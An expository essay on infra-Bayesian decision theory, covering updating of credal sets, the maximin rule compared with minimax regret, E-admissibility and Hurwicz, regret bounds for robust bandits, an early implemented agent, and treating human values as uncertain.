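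Consequentialism is the intuitive principle that an agent should ignore what can no longer happen. As *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) explains, no update rule can combine it with dynamic consistency for every set of priors. Infra-Bayesianism gives up consequentialism. An alternative is to keep it and have the agent predict how it will choose later, then pick the best plan that it will actually follow.

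Hanany and Klibanoff argue for consistency partly because an inconsistent agent may not want free information. If yellow pays $100, the bettor who conditions each member would rather commit to red without hearing anything about the ball, since hearing "not yellow" would lead to a switch that reduces the plan's lower expectation from $66.67 to $58.33. Kosoy adds that learning guarantees compare policies from the agent's starting point, so an algorithm built to meet them should stick to plans made at that point. But Kosoy accepts that an agent sometimes shouldn't defer to its past self, for example when it has since done calculations that its past self couldn't.

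Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, trace the conflict to two different games against an imaginary bookie. In the first game the bookie picks a distribution before the evidence appears, and in the second the bookie sees the evidence first. In their example, an agent sees a signal and then predicts a variable that equals 1 with probability 2/3. The signal may be related to the variable in any way. If the bookie has to choose before the signal appears, the agent's best plan is to ignore the signal and always predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. If the bookie chooses after seeing the signal, the probability that the variable equals 1 could be anything from 0 to 1 whichever signal appears, so the agent's best response is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. The infra-Bayesian update is right for the first game, and conditioning each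 distribution in the set is right for the second.

The two games agree if the credal set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the evidence with other members' predictions about what follows. The set containing P and Q is not rectangular. Making it rectangular would add a distribution that gives the evidence a probability of 0.5, as P does, and x a value of 0.1, as Q does. The lower expectation of planning to choose x would then be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.45, which is less than y's 0.65, so the agent would plan to choose y from the start. A designer can therefore make ordinary conditioning safe by enlarging the set, but this adds possibilities that the original belief excluded.

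### Why the update needs the utility function

The equivalent rule that Kosoy credits to Gilboa and Schmeidler comes from their 1993 article *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. To compare two actions after some evidence, the rule assigns both the same outcome in the branch that the evidence excluded, then compares the complete plans using the original beliefs. This keeps the agent consistent if the assigned outcome is the one it would have had in that branch. Gilboa and Schmeidler are better known for a special case, maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the members of the set that gave the evidence the highest probability. For many sets of priors, this amounts to assuming that the excluded branch would have had the best possible outcome. Hanany and Klibanoff include maximum likelihood updating among the rules that can make an agent reverse its plan, along with conditioning every member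 of the set. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) derives the latter rule from axioms about preferences.

Neither of those rules can always be right, because both ignore the value of the excluded branch. This value, v, was 0.8 in the P and Q example above. If v varies and the rest of the example stays the same, the best original plan is x when v is above about 0.51 and y when it is below. But conditioning every member leads to y whatever v is, and maximum likelihood updating always discards Q and leads to x. Any other rule that ignores v will also contradict the best original plan for some values of v.

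To work out v, the agent needs to know its utility function and what it would have done if the evidence hadn't appeared, as well as its credal set. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same credal set and the same evidence can therefore end up with different beliefs if their utility functions differ. An ordinary Bayesian can update its beliefs without using its utility function, because under a single distribution the excluded branch adds the same amount to every option and cancels out.

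In a minimum over hypotheses, a larger constant makes a hypothesis less influential, because it is less likely to be the worst case. Q therefore dominates the decision when v is 0 and has almost no influence when v is 1. The informal introduction *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* compares an excluded branch worth 0 with one worth 1 and mistakenly concludes that the higher value favours the hypothesis that explained the evidence badly, because it treats a larger constant as stronger belief.

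When v is 0, Q dominates and the agent chooses y, giving up 0.2 of expected value under P to gain 0.004 under Q. A Bayesian who thought P had even a 2% chance of being right would choose x. The agent's choice comes from the maximin rule, which needs its own defence, and the update only carries out the plan that rule selected. A designer who thinks P and Q should have probabilities can instead make them separate laws with an ordinary prior, and then v no longer matters.

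An agent that could compute its whole policy at the start would never need to update. Updating lets an agent make decisions as they come up, but the constant b still depends on the value of everything that might have happened and didn't. With a known utility function, the agent can calculate b, but if it is unsure what people value, it has no single number to use.

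## The maximin rule and its rivals

For an agent with a single law, the maximin rule chooses the policy

π* = argmax over π of (min over p in C(π) of E_p[U]),

where C(π) is the credal set that the law assigns to policy π and U is the utility of the whole history. An agent with several laws averages their minima, using its prior. Statisticians call the rule Γ-maximin, or Γ-minimax when they count losses.

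Credal sets do not require the maximin rule. An agent with the same beliefs could instead judge a policy by its best case, by a compromise between its best and worst cases, or by how far it falls short of the alternatives.

### A guaranteed minimum

Kosoy's main defence of the rule is that it gives a guarantee. A law's value is the highest lower expectation that any policy can achieve under it. If the true environment satisfies one of the agent's laws, and the class of laws is learnable, a patient enough agent earns at least about that law's value, even though it didn't know at the start which law that was.

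Kosoy and Pathak state this precisely for robust bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions. After each pick x, an adversary chooses a distribution from the credal set h*(x) that the true hypothesis allows, and the learner sees the outcome y and collects a reward r(x, y). The value of the true hypothesis is

V* = max over x of (min over P in h*(x) of E_P[r(x, y)]),

and the regret after T rounds is T × V* minus the expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward per round eventually gets as close to V* as anyone likes, or exceeds it.

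Suppose someone refills an urn of 100 balls before every round. The bettor can bet on red for a prize of $100, bet on black for a prize of $60, or take a guaranteed $30. One law allows anything from 25 to 75 red balls. Its value is $30, because a bet on red could be worth as little as $25 and a bet on black as little as $15. Another law allows only 60 or more red balls, and its value is $60, from betting on red. If the first law is true but the urn happens to hold at least 60 red balls every round, the bettor can't discover that the second law is false. This does no harm, because betting on red then earns at least $60 a round on average, twice what the first law guarantees. If the number of red balls later drops to 25, the bettor loses more often, discovers that the second law is false, and goes back to taking the guaranteed $30. Kosoy and Pathak make the same point about their learner, which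 never needs to learn about freedom that the adversary doesn't use.

Best-case reasoning provides no such guarantee. Under the first law, it leads to betting on red, which could be worth $75 a round or only $25.

Kosoy has also described an unpublished theorem that, under mild conditions, almost any guarantee a designer might want can take this form. The theorem concerns a series of increasingly strict guarantees, each of which sets a minimum expected utility for every possible environment. According to the theorem, some infra-Bayesian belief makes the maximin rule choose the policy that meets the strictest achievable guarantee.

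The guarantee doesn't cover classes of laws that contain traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences. In an example from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the agent first chooses between move A, which sends it permanently to Heaven, and move B, which sends it permanently to Hell. A second environment swaps the two moves. An agent that chooses A with probability q loses a fraction 1 − q of the available reward in the first environment and q in the second. Every policy therefore loses at least half the reward in one of them, including the policy that the maximin rule recommends. The real world is full of traps, such as death, and classical learning theory has the same problem with them.

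The guarantee is also less attractive when the guaranteed minimum is low. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) recommends the rule for decision makers, such as regulators, who want protection from unsupported optimism, but warns that it can be too conservative when the set of distributions is broad or includes extreme ones.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

A second defence starts from an agent's preferences between acts. An act assigns a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world, and a constant act assigns the same lottery to every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) use six axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, the working paper behind their 1989 result.

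| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive |
| Certainty-independence | Blending two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportions, never changes which is better |
| Continuity | If f is better than g and g is better than h, some blend of f and h is better than g and another is worse |
| Monotonicity | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall |
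| Uncertainty aversion (contested) | If two acts are equally good, any blend of them is at least as good as either |
| Non-degeneracy | The agent prefers some act to some other act |

An agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. The sixth axiom makes that set unique.

Gilboa and Schmeidler regard four of the axioms as common and two, certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion, as less so. Certainty-independence applies only to blends with constant acts. It replaces a stronger axiom from the standard theory, which applies to blends with any act and which Ellsberg's subjects violate. The stronger axiom requires someone who is indifferent between bets on red and black in the unknown urn to stay indifferent after each bet is blended half and half with a bet on black. But the first blend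 is worth $50 whatever the colour, because its two halves hedge each other, while the second is just the original bet on black. Blending with a constant act provides no hedge, so the weaker axiom allows Ellsberg's pattern.

Uncertainty aversion makes the agent pessimistic. If the axiom required instead that a blend is never better than the acts in it, the same mathematics would have the agent judge each act by its highest expected utility in the set instead of its lowest. The theorem therefore can't persuade someone who doubts that an agent should be averse to uncertainty at all. Epstein (1999) raised a narrower problem. The axiom is about blends of lotteries, and Epstein wanted a definition of uncertainty aversion that suited the more widely used framework in which acts lead directly to outcomes.

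Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues object to giving up the stronger axiom because agents that do so behave incoherently in some multi-step problems (*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*). The infra-Bayesian update avoids plan reversals, but only by letting outcomes that can no longer happen affect the decision.

Kosoy and Pathak cite the theorem in support of maximin and call its axioms natural. However, Gilboa and Schmeidler's set summarizes the agent's choices and may be smaller than the set of distributions consistent with the evidence. A bettor who knows nothing about an urn might still bet as if the probability of red were between 0.4 and 0.6. The axioms permit this, so they don't require an agent that starts with a credal set to use the worst distribution in it.

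### Four rules and one urn

The urn with 25 to 75 red balls is enough to show how the maximin rule differs from its main rivals. In the table, an option's shortfall is how far its expected value falls below that of the best option under the same distribution. The shortfall is always largest at one end of the interval.

| | 25 red balls | 75 red balls | Lower expectation | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
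| Bet on red | $25 | $75 | $25 | $20 |
| Bet on black | $45 | $15 | $15 | $60 |
| Take the money | $30 | $30 | $30 | $45 |

The maximin rule takes the money. Minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest largest shortfall, bets on red.

E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Betting on black is best if the expected number of red balls is below 37.5, and betting on red is best if it is above 37.5. The better of the two bets is always worth at least $37.50, so E-admissibility rules out taking the money, which is the only option maximin recommends.

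Maximality permits an option unless a single other option beats it under every distribution. It permits all three options here, because the money beats each bet at one end of the interval and loses to it at the other.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that options permitted by E-admissibility or recommended by maximin are always maximal. In an example with six gambles on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70, maximin recommends only the fifth gamble, E-admissibility permits the first three, and maximality permits all four of these. Troffaes also shows that choosing randomly between the second and third gambles can beat the fifth under every distribution. In the urn example, a bettor who bets on red with probability 3/8 and on black otherwise has an expected payoff of $37.50 however many balls are red. If this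 option is available, all the rules reject the money. It isn't available if the urn's contents can depend on the bettor's random choice, as in Kosoy and Pathak's game, where the adversary sees the action first.

A common argument for having a single prior is that an agent without one could accept several bets that together guarantee a loss. Schervish and colleagues prove that maximin, E-admissibility and maximality all avoid this if the agent accepts only bets that the rule strictly favours over not betting. Choosing between these three rules therefore requires some other argument.

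Minimax regret is less cautious than maximin in this example, but its ranking of two options can depend on a third. If the prize for black rises from $60 to $96, the largest shortfalls become $47 for red, $51 for black and $45 for the money. The minimax regret choice then switches from red to the money, although only the prize for black has changed. The maximin choice is the money in both cases. As *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains, the two rules agree for a single prior, where the benchmark is the same for every option. With several priors, the benchmark changes from one prior to the next, so the rules can disagree.

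Kosoy points out that minimax regret reduces to maximin if hypotheses can depend on the utility function. For example, an a-measure's constant can add $30 to every value in the first column of the original table, which makes the best value $75 in both columns. The lower expectations become $55 for red, $15 for black and $30 for the money, so the maximin choice is now to bet on red. The constants would have to change whenever the options did.

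E-admissibility and maximality can leave an agent with several permitted options and no way to choose. Levi used E-admissibility only as a first step, followed by other considerations such as security against bad results. *Should you go with your best guess?* defends maximality partly because it lets someone who can't tell which option has better consequences overall decide on other moral grounds. The essay argues that such a person shouldn't invent a probability to break the tie. Slightly improving one option may not settle the choice either. Raising the guaranteed $30 to $31 leaves all three options permitted. The essay accepts that a very wide set of distributions makes a great many actions permissible. That is a serious drawback for an artificial agent, whose designers would need a second rule to determine what it does.

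### Sets and their convex hulls

A set of distributions and its convex hull give the same lower expectations, so maximin selects the same options for both. Maximality does too, because it depends only on whether one option has higher expected utility than another under every distribution in the set, and an option that has higher expected utility under two distributions also has it under every mixture of them.

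Unlike maximin, E-admissibility can give different answers for a set of distributions and for its convex hull. Suppose we know the urn holds either 25 or 75 red balls, and the guaranteed amount is $40. Betting on black is best in the first case and betting on red in the second, so E-admissibility rules out the money. The convex hull also contains the distribution in which the probability of red is 0.35. Under that distribution, red is worth $35, black $39 and the money $40, so E-admissibility permits the money. Maximin selects the money with either set.

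Infra-Bayesians can therefore use convex sets without deciding whether a blend of two reasonable views is also reasonable. Someone using E-admissibility would have to decide, because adding the blend can change which actions are permissible.

### Which rules can an agent learn to follow?

Kosoy's third argument asks what an agent could learn if it used another rule. The analysis covers rules that give a score to the credal set for a short stretch of history, starting at a random time. Later starting times are less likely, by a discount factor γ. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more patient. A class of laws is learnable under a rule D if there are policies π_γ, chosen without knowing which law is true, such that for every law in the class

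(max over π of D(π)) − D(π_γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

Under maximin, the class of all communicating laws with finitely many states is learnable. "Communicating" roughly means that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it can recover from its mistakes.

Maximin is not the only rule with this property. Economists use the Hurwicz criterion, which scores an option by

α × (highest expected value) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected value),

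where α is a number from 0 to 1. Kosoy found that natural classes are learnable for any α. They also seem to be learnable under any rule that never gives a larger set a lower score, including pure best-case reasoning. Such rules in effect treat whatever the law leaves open as if it were on the agent's side, and Kosoy considers them uninteresting. Learnability fails in general if the score is the sum of two lower expectations for different reward functions, or of a lower expectation and a score that rises as the set grows.

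Kosoy left open whether any other continuous rules are learnable, and the question appears to be unresolved. A proof that none are would be a new kind of justification, since the usual axioms for decision theory don't mention learning, but it would still leave the Hurwicz criterion as a rival for every value of α. Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 defence of maximin cites preference axioms instead of such a proof.

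Kosoy answers that this rival reduces to maximin with a different set. For the original urn with α = 0.2, red scores 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 25 = $35, black scores $21 and the money scores $30, so red is the best choice under this criterion. Blending every distribution in the set with the one most favourable to red, which gets a weight of 0.2, shrinks the interval for the probability of red from 0.25–0.75 to 0.35–0.75. Under maximin, red is then worth $35, black $15 and the money $30, so red is again the best choice.

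This works in general because the chosen option's new lower expectation equals its old Hurwicz score, and no other option's new lower expectation can exceed its own old score. Kosoy adds that if the agent's prior favours simple hypotheses, the altered prior usually does too, provided that the utility function is simple and α isn't close to 1. A complicated utility function makes the altered prior more biased.

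The reduction makes the choice of rule look less important and the choice of set more important. A designer who finds maximin too pessimistic can keep the rule and narrow the set, but the narrower set excludes some distributions that the evidence allows.

### Why not assume the best?

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected that nothing in infra-Bayesianism seems to require worst-case reasoning. Shah suspected that best-case reasoning would give all the same results if the rest of the theory were changed to match, and that many other rules might work too. Risk aversion didn't seem to Shah a sufficient reason to choose worst-case reasoning, since people's risk aversion is quite unlike literal worst-case reasoning.

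Shah was right about the results on predictors that are never wrong. To represent such a predictor, Kosoy and Appel let the environment commit to a prediction and give the agent infinite utility if the prediction is false. A false prediction is then never the worst case, so a maximin agent plans as if the predictor were always right. Shah asked whether a best-case agent would behave the same way if false predictions were infinitely bad instead, and Kosoy agreed that it would.

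Kosoy's main reply was that maximin guarantees a minimum outcome, while best-case reasoning has no comparable guarantee. This is a better answer than learnability, since best-case reasoning also seems to be learnable, or Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, which assumes uncertainty aversion. But wanting a guarantee is already a form of caution, so this reply is unlikely to convince someone who would trade a higher minimum for a better chance of doing well.

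Kosoy also argued that infra-Bayesian beliefs can represent many kinds of risk aversion, because any suitably concave way of valuing bets corresponds to an infradistribution. Shah worried that this confuses how cautious an agent is with what it thinks is true. Suppose every second bit of a sequence comes from a fair coin, and an agent picks the rest and seems slightly more likely to pick 1 than 0. A risk-averse bettor might make a small bet on 1 for the agent's bits, but a bettor with complete Knightian uncertainty about those bits would never bet on them.

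An infra-Bayesian agent can handle this case with two laws, one that puts no constraint on the bits and one under which 1 is more common. A good policy is to bet on 1 occasionally and stop after losing too often. This policy profits if the second law is true and loses little if it isn't. The agent's caution comes from its prior as well as from the maximin rule.

### The meteor

Another common objection is that the worst case is nearly always absurd. A person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody plans their day around it. Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to either, because one of its laws can cap the probability of a stroke. The agent can learn that this law holds and plan accordingly. It assumes the worst only about things that none of its laws make predictable.

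In one discussion of the theory, a gambler at a row of slot machines thinks a meteor might come through the ceiling. Suppose the evening is normal under one law, while another law allows anything, including the meteor. With a prior over the two, the gambler could ignore the second law if no choice mattered under it. But some actions, such as saying goodbye to family, may still be worthwhile in the gambler's last hours. The utilities below are illustrative.

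| | Normal evening | Anything possible | Prior of 95% and 5% | Knightian uncertainty between the laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble all evening | 0.900 | 0 | 0.855 | 0 |
| Phone home, then gamble | 0.898 | 0.10 | 0.858 | 0.10 |
| Spend the evening on goodbyes | 0.500 | 0.15 | 0.483 | 0.15 |

With the prior, the gambler makes a quick phone call and then gambles, because the call makes a normal evening almost no worse. Long goodbyes would be best only if the second law had a probability above about 89%. With Knightian uncertainty between the laws, the gambler spends the whole evening on goodbyes.

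The prior limits the agent's pessimism, but only if the designers give enough weight to laws that rule out disasters. A pessimistic law can still determine what the agent does if, under that law, some drastic precaution would make a large difference. One critic imagined an agent that understands everything in a physics laboratory except one kind of particle, and blows up the building in case the particle is dangerous. Kosoy answered that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't begin with complete Knightian uncertainty about whatever it fails to understand, because it has a prior over laws. This answers the objection if most of the weight is on laws under which the particle is harmless. But if the agent thinks that blowing up the building might prevent something far worse, even a small weight on a law under which the particle is dangerous could lead it to do so, as it could for an ordinary Bayesian.

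## What infra-Bayesian learners have been proved and shown to do

The maximin rule's guarantee applies to agents that are patient enough. The amount of patience and computation they need is known mostly for robust bandits, repeated games in which an adversary controls whatever the true hypothesis leaves unspecified. Researchers have also run one small test of a working infra-Bayesian agent.

### The robust bandit game

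Kosoy introduced the game in 2024 as "imprecise bandits". Each round, the learner picks an action, called an arm. The adversary then picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and collects the reward. The adversary can pick a different distribution each round, based on everything that has happened so far.

In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. People from one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. A hypothesis fixes the expected total number of these trips and the expected number of trips on the third road, but not how the total divides between beach and cinema. That split could depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

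Suppose there are 1,000 leisure trips and 50 trips on the third road, and each light lasts between one and two minutes. If a light is red for r minutes and green for g, a driver finds it red with probability r/(r + g) and then waits r/2 minutes on average. The expected wait is therefore r²/(2(r + g)). The table gives the total waiting time in minutes.

| Setting | All go to the beach | All go to the cinema | Worst case |
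|---|---|---|---|
| Every light lasts one minute | 275 | 275 | 275 |
| Two minutes of green for the beach route only | 213 | 296 | 296 |
| Two minutes of green for both leisure routes | 233 | 233 | 233 |

No setting has a better worst case than the last one, so the value of this hypothesis, V*, is −233 minutes. Regret is V* minus what the learner earns, added up over all rounds. A day with one-minute lights adds 42 minutes of regret. A day that favours the beach route subtracts about 20 if everyone goes to the beach and adds 63 if everyone goes to the cinema.

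Most work on adversarial bandits instead compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight. On a day when everyone goes to the beach, the best setting favours the beach route at one crossing and the third road at the other, for a total of 208 minutes. The last setting in the table falls 25 minutes short of that. Kosoy gives up this stricter standard to make weaker assumptions, which allow drivers to change their habits abruptly when a light passes some threshold. There may also be infinitely many possible settings.

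### Regret that grows like the square root of time

Kosoy's learning algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It is optimistic about which of them is true, so it picks the one with the highest worst-case value. Using the worst case makes it pessimistic about whatever that hypothesis leaves uncertain. It then plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set.

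Suppose the most optimistic remaining hypothesis implies at most 200 minutes of waiting for the city. If the average wait is 200 minutes or less, the city is doing at least as well as V*, because the true hypothesis is still in the set and can't imply a lower maximum. If the average wait is longer, the trip counts must differ from what the hypothesis predicted, and the city can rule it out, so the learner loses reward only while it is gaining information.

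Kosoy proved that regret after T rounds grows at most like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the hypotheses impose linear equations on the expected outcome. The bound on average regret per round therefore halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The bound depends on the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses but not on the number of arms, because the learner only plays arms that are best under some hypothesis.

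It also depends on the angle at which the equations cut the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis restricts the expected outcome to a line across it. If the line is 0.60 from the centre, moving it out to 0.61 shortens the part inside the disc by about 1%. If it is 0.99 from the centre, moving it out to 1.00 shrinks that part to a single point. So when a line crosses the disc near its edge, a tiny error in its position can badly distort the learner's idea of what the adversary can do. Kosoy proved that some dependence on this angle is unavoidable.

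The √T rate can't be improved in general. Ordinary linear bandits, in which each arm has a fixed expected reward, are a special case of the game, and their regret is known to grow at least that fast. But regret can grow as slowly as log T if every hypothesis that could lead the learner to choose a worse arm also predicts clearly different outcomes for that arm.

Hypotheses that impose inequalities can be much harder to learn. In one family that Kosoy analysed, with arms in D dimensions, regret over T rounds must grow at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)). For D = 21, that is T^0.9, which is about 4,000 when T is 10,000, while √T is 100.

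### Which classes are learnable

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended the theory beyond linear equations. They call a class learnable if some learner's regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1. This is stricter than the earlier definition, which didn't require any particular rate.

Appel and Kosoy's test for learnability starts from the learner's current forecast of what each arm will do. Some hypotheses will be almost consistent with that forecast for the arms the learner is likely to play, so playing those arms won't rule them out. The learner should therefore choose arms that would do well whichever of these hypotheses is true. Appel and Kosoy measure the regret that remains even with the best choice of arms, and how quickly it shrinks as the tolerance for "almost consistent" is tightened. The class of hypotheses is learnable if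 this regret shrinks at least as fast as some power of the tolerance and the learner can forecast well enough. It isn't learnable if the regret shrinks more slowly than every power.

The learner's forecasts must be consistent with the true hypothesis and must not overestimate the reward. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, and the actual average is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy's solution imitates a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts contradict it. A pessimistic bettor profits when the forecast reward is higher than what the learner gets. The algorithm sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which means that no bettor can keep profiting and both kinds of error stay small.

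For linear bandits, this method improves the bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis class from quadratic to linear. It also applies to episodic reinforcement learning, where the agent moves between states and the adversary influences each move. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, regret after T episodes grows at most like H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy note that comparing the learner with the best policy in hindsight would make some of these problems intractable, because regret would grow exponentially with episode length.

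*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* described the guarantees proved for general environments as "pretty weak". The newer bounds are much more precise, but they cover rounds and episodes that start afresh, so an agent that ruins one episode gets another. These results therefore don't solve the problem of traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences.

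### Learning with limited computation

A learner that needs few rounds is still useless if choosing each arm takes too long to compute. Kosoy's 2024 analysis ignored computing time, and Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first learner for a linear case that runs in polynomial time and has regret of about √T. In their case, the rewards and constraints are linear, and the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball.

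The learner represents what it knows as an ellipsoid containing the combinations of arms and average outcomes that it treats as possible. In a first version of the algorithm, it plays one arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log n of them can happen. A block that leads to an enlargement can cost up to about n in regret. Any other block costs about √n, because averaging n noisy outcomes leaves an error of about 1/√n per round. There are at most T/n of these blocks, so the total regret is roughly

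n + T/√n,

which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3).

The final version checks the average after every round instead of at the end of each block, and moves on as soon as the outcomes are surprising enough. This reduces regret to about √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found this improvement after Kosoy and Pathak gave it their accumulated notes.

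Any of three small changes makes the problem NP-hard: letting the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, letting the arms form a general shape with flat faces, or letting the coefficients of the outcome in the constraints depend on the arm. A polynomial-time learner for the changed problems whose regret grows as T to a power below 1 would imply that P = NP, or a closely related statement if the learner uses randomness. In each case, finding the best arm is hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis. For simplex outcomes, for example, finding it would also solve the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

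Knowing how to find the best arm for each hypothesis isn't always enough either. In another construction, the arms and the hypotheses are both groups of k people, and the best arm under a hypothesis is that hypothesis's own group. The adversary shows the learner the same friendship network every round. Any group of k mutual friends could be the true hypothesis, so a learner with low regret has to find such a group, which is an NP-hard problem.

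The simplex result matters most in practice, because a simplex is the natural way to represent probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. Kosoy's 2024 examples include a doctor who adjusts a patient's medication each month and records which of three symptoms appear. Studies predict two of the symptoms fairly well, and the third is unpredictable. The √T bound covers this problem, but the polynomial-time learner doesn't. The hardness results concern worst cases as problem size grows without limit, so a problem with only eight combinations of symptoms may be manageable. If there are only a few arms, an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits is efficient.

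### The first implemented agent

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian agent. They tested it on small problems in which only what the agent has learned carries over from one round to the next.

One was an interval bandit with two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The first arm's chance of giving 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process sets new chances within these ranges every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its average reward can fall short of the better arm's by up to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 a round, compared with up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for an agent that always plays the first arm.

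This comparison provides little evidence about Bayesian agents in general. The Bayesian agents in the test were certain that the chances were at one corner of the allowed range, and the first arm is the better choice at some corners. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also choose the second arm.

They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts the agent will leave an open box containing $1. The agent correctly left the dollar whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate. But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

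The trap bandit is a better test of learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe. The Bayesian agents it is compared with assign a probability to risky worlds.

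| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% sure of risk | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% sure of risk | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% sure of risk | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These numbers fit runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent plays the trapped arm. The expected loss per play is then 0.3 − (0.7 − 10) = 9.6, so in a typical risky world the infra-Bayesian agent plays the arm once and then avoids it, while the badly misinformed Bayesian plays it about 64 times. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts on it, lowered the misinformed Bayesian's median regret only to 595.2.

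In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent uses what it learns about the arms to avoid the better one. It loses 0.4 each round it plays the worse arm, so a median loss of 39.6 means that it played that arm in 99 of its 100 rounds.

The experiment shows that maximin protects an agent against a prior that underestimates risk, but the misinformed Bayesian is an extreme comparison, since it assigns 1% probability to something that is true 99% of the time. If q is the probability of a risky world, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10q on average, which is less than the other arm's 0.3 whenever q is above 0.04. A Bayesian who thought risky worlds even 5% likely would have been just as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

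Aryal and colleagues' program is limited to small problems and can't yet plan over several steps. They also say that its regret is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This doesn't contradict the √T bounds, because the experiments compare the agent with one that knows the true world, while the theory compares it with V*, which is 0.4 a round in the interval bandit and 0.3 in the trap bandit. By the theory's measure, the agent succeeds even in safe worlds, where it earns about 0.3 a round and could have earned 0.7.

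Throughout this work, the learner knows the reward function. Appel and Kosoy's agent calculates its reward from its action and what it observes, and the trap bandit's agent knows that losing 1,000 is bad. For a more realistic version of the traffic problem, Kosoy suggests scoring each day by a combination of travel time and accidents. The city could learn how its lights affect both, but someone would have to decide beforehand how many minutes of waiting are as bad as one accident.

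## Treating human values as part of the uncertain world

If the city doesn't know how many minutes of waiting are as bad as one accident, the simplest response is to treat that number as another unknown feature of the world, like the drivers' habits, and to consider the worst case over both.

### One function for outcomes and values

In the standard set-up of decision theory, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes, a decision maker knows a welfare function w(c, s), the value of making choice c in state s, but doesn't know which state is the true one. To extend this to values, we can put them inside the state. A state is then a pair (ω, v), where ω is a history of actions and observations and v is a value hypothesis, meaning one candidate utility function for what people want. A single function scores every pair:

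U(ω, v) = v(ω).

The agent knows U even though it doesn't know v. A law now assigns each policy π a credal set C(π) of distributions over pairs, and the maximin rule becomes

π* = argmax over π of (min over p in C(π) of E_p[U(ω, v)]).

The mathematics of infra-Bayesian beliefs works for any known payoff function, so it applies to U unchanged. The update also needs an expected value for the excluded branch, which it lacked when values were uncertain. The construction supplies one because each member of the set is a distribution over pairs. But the agent never observes v, so it can't work out its reward from what it sees, whereas Appel and Kosoy's learner can. Learning from people's feedback is therefore a separate problem.

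The minimum has to be taken over facts and values together because which facts are worst can depend on the values. Suppose the assistant with the photographs is considering deleting near-duplicates. If the user wants to free up space, the worst case is that there are few near-duplicates to delete, but if the user wants to keep everything, the worst case is that the software mistakes different pictures for duplicates.

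Operations researchers already plan this way when they are unsure of a client's preferences. They collect the set of all utility functions that fit what they know, such as which lotteries the client prefers and whether the client is risk averse. They then choose the decision with the best worst-case expected utility over that set. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) uses this rule but warns that it can be too conservative when the set is large.

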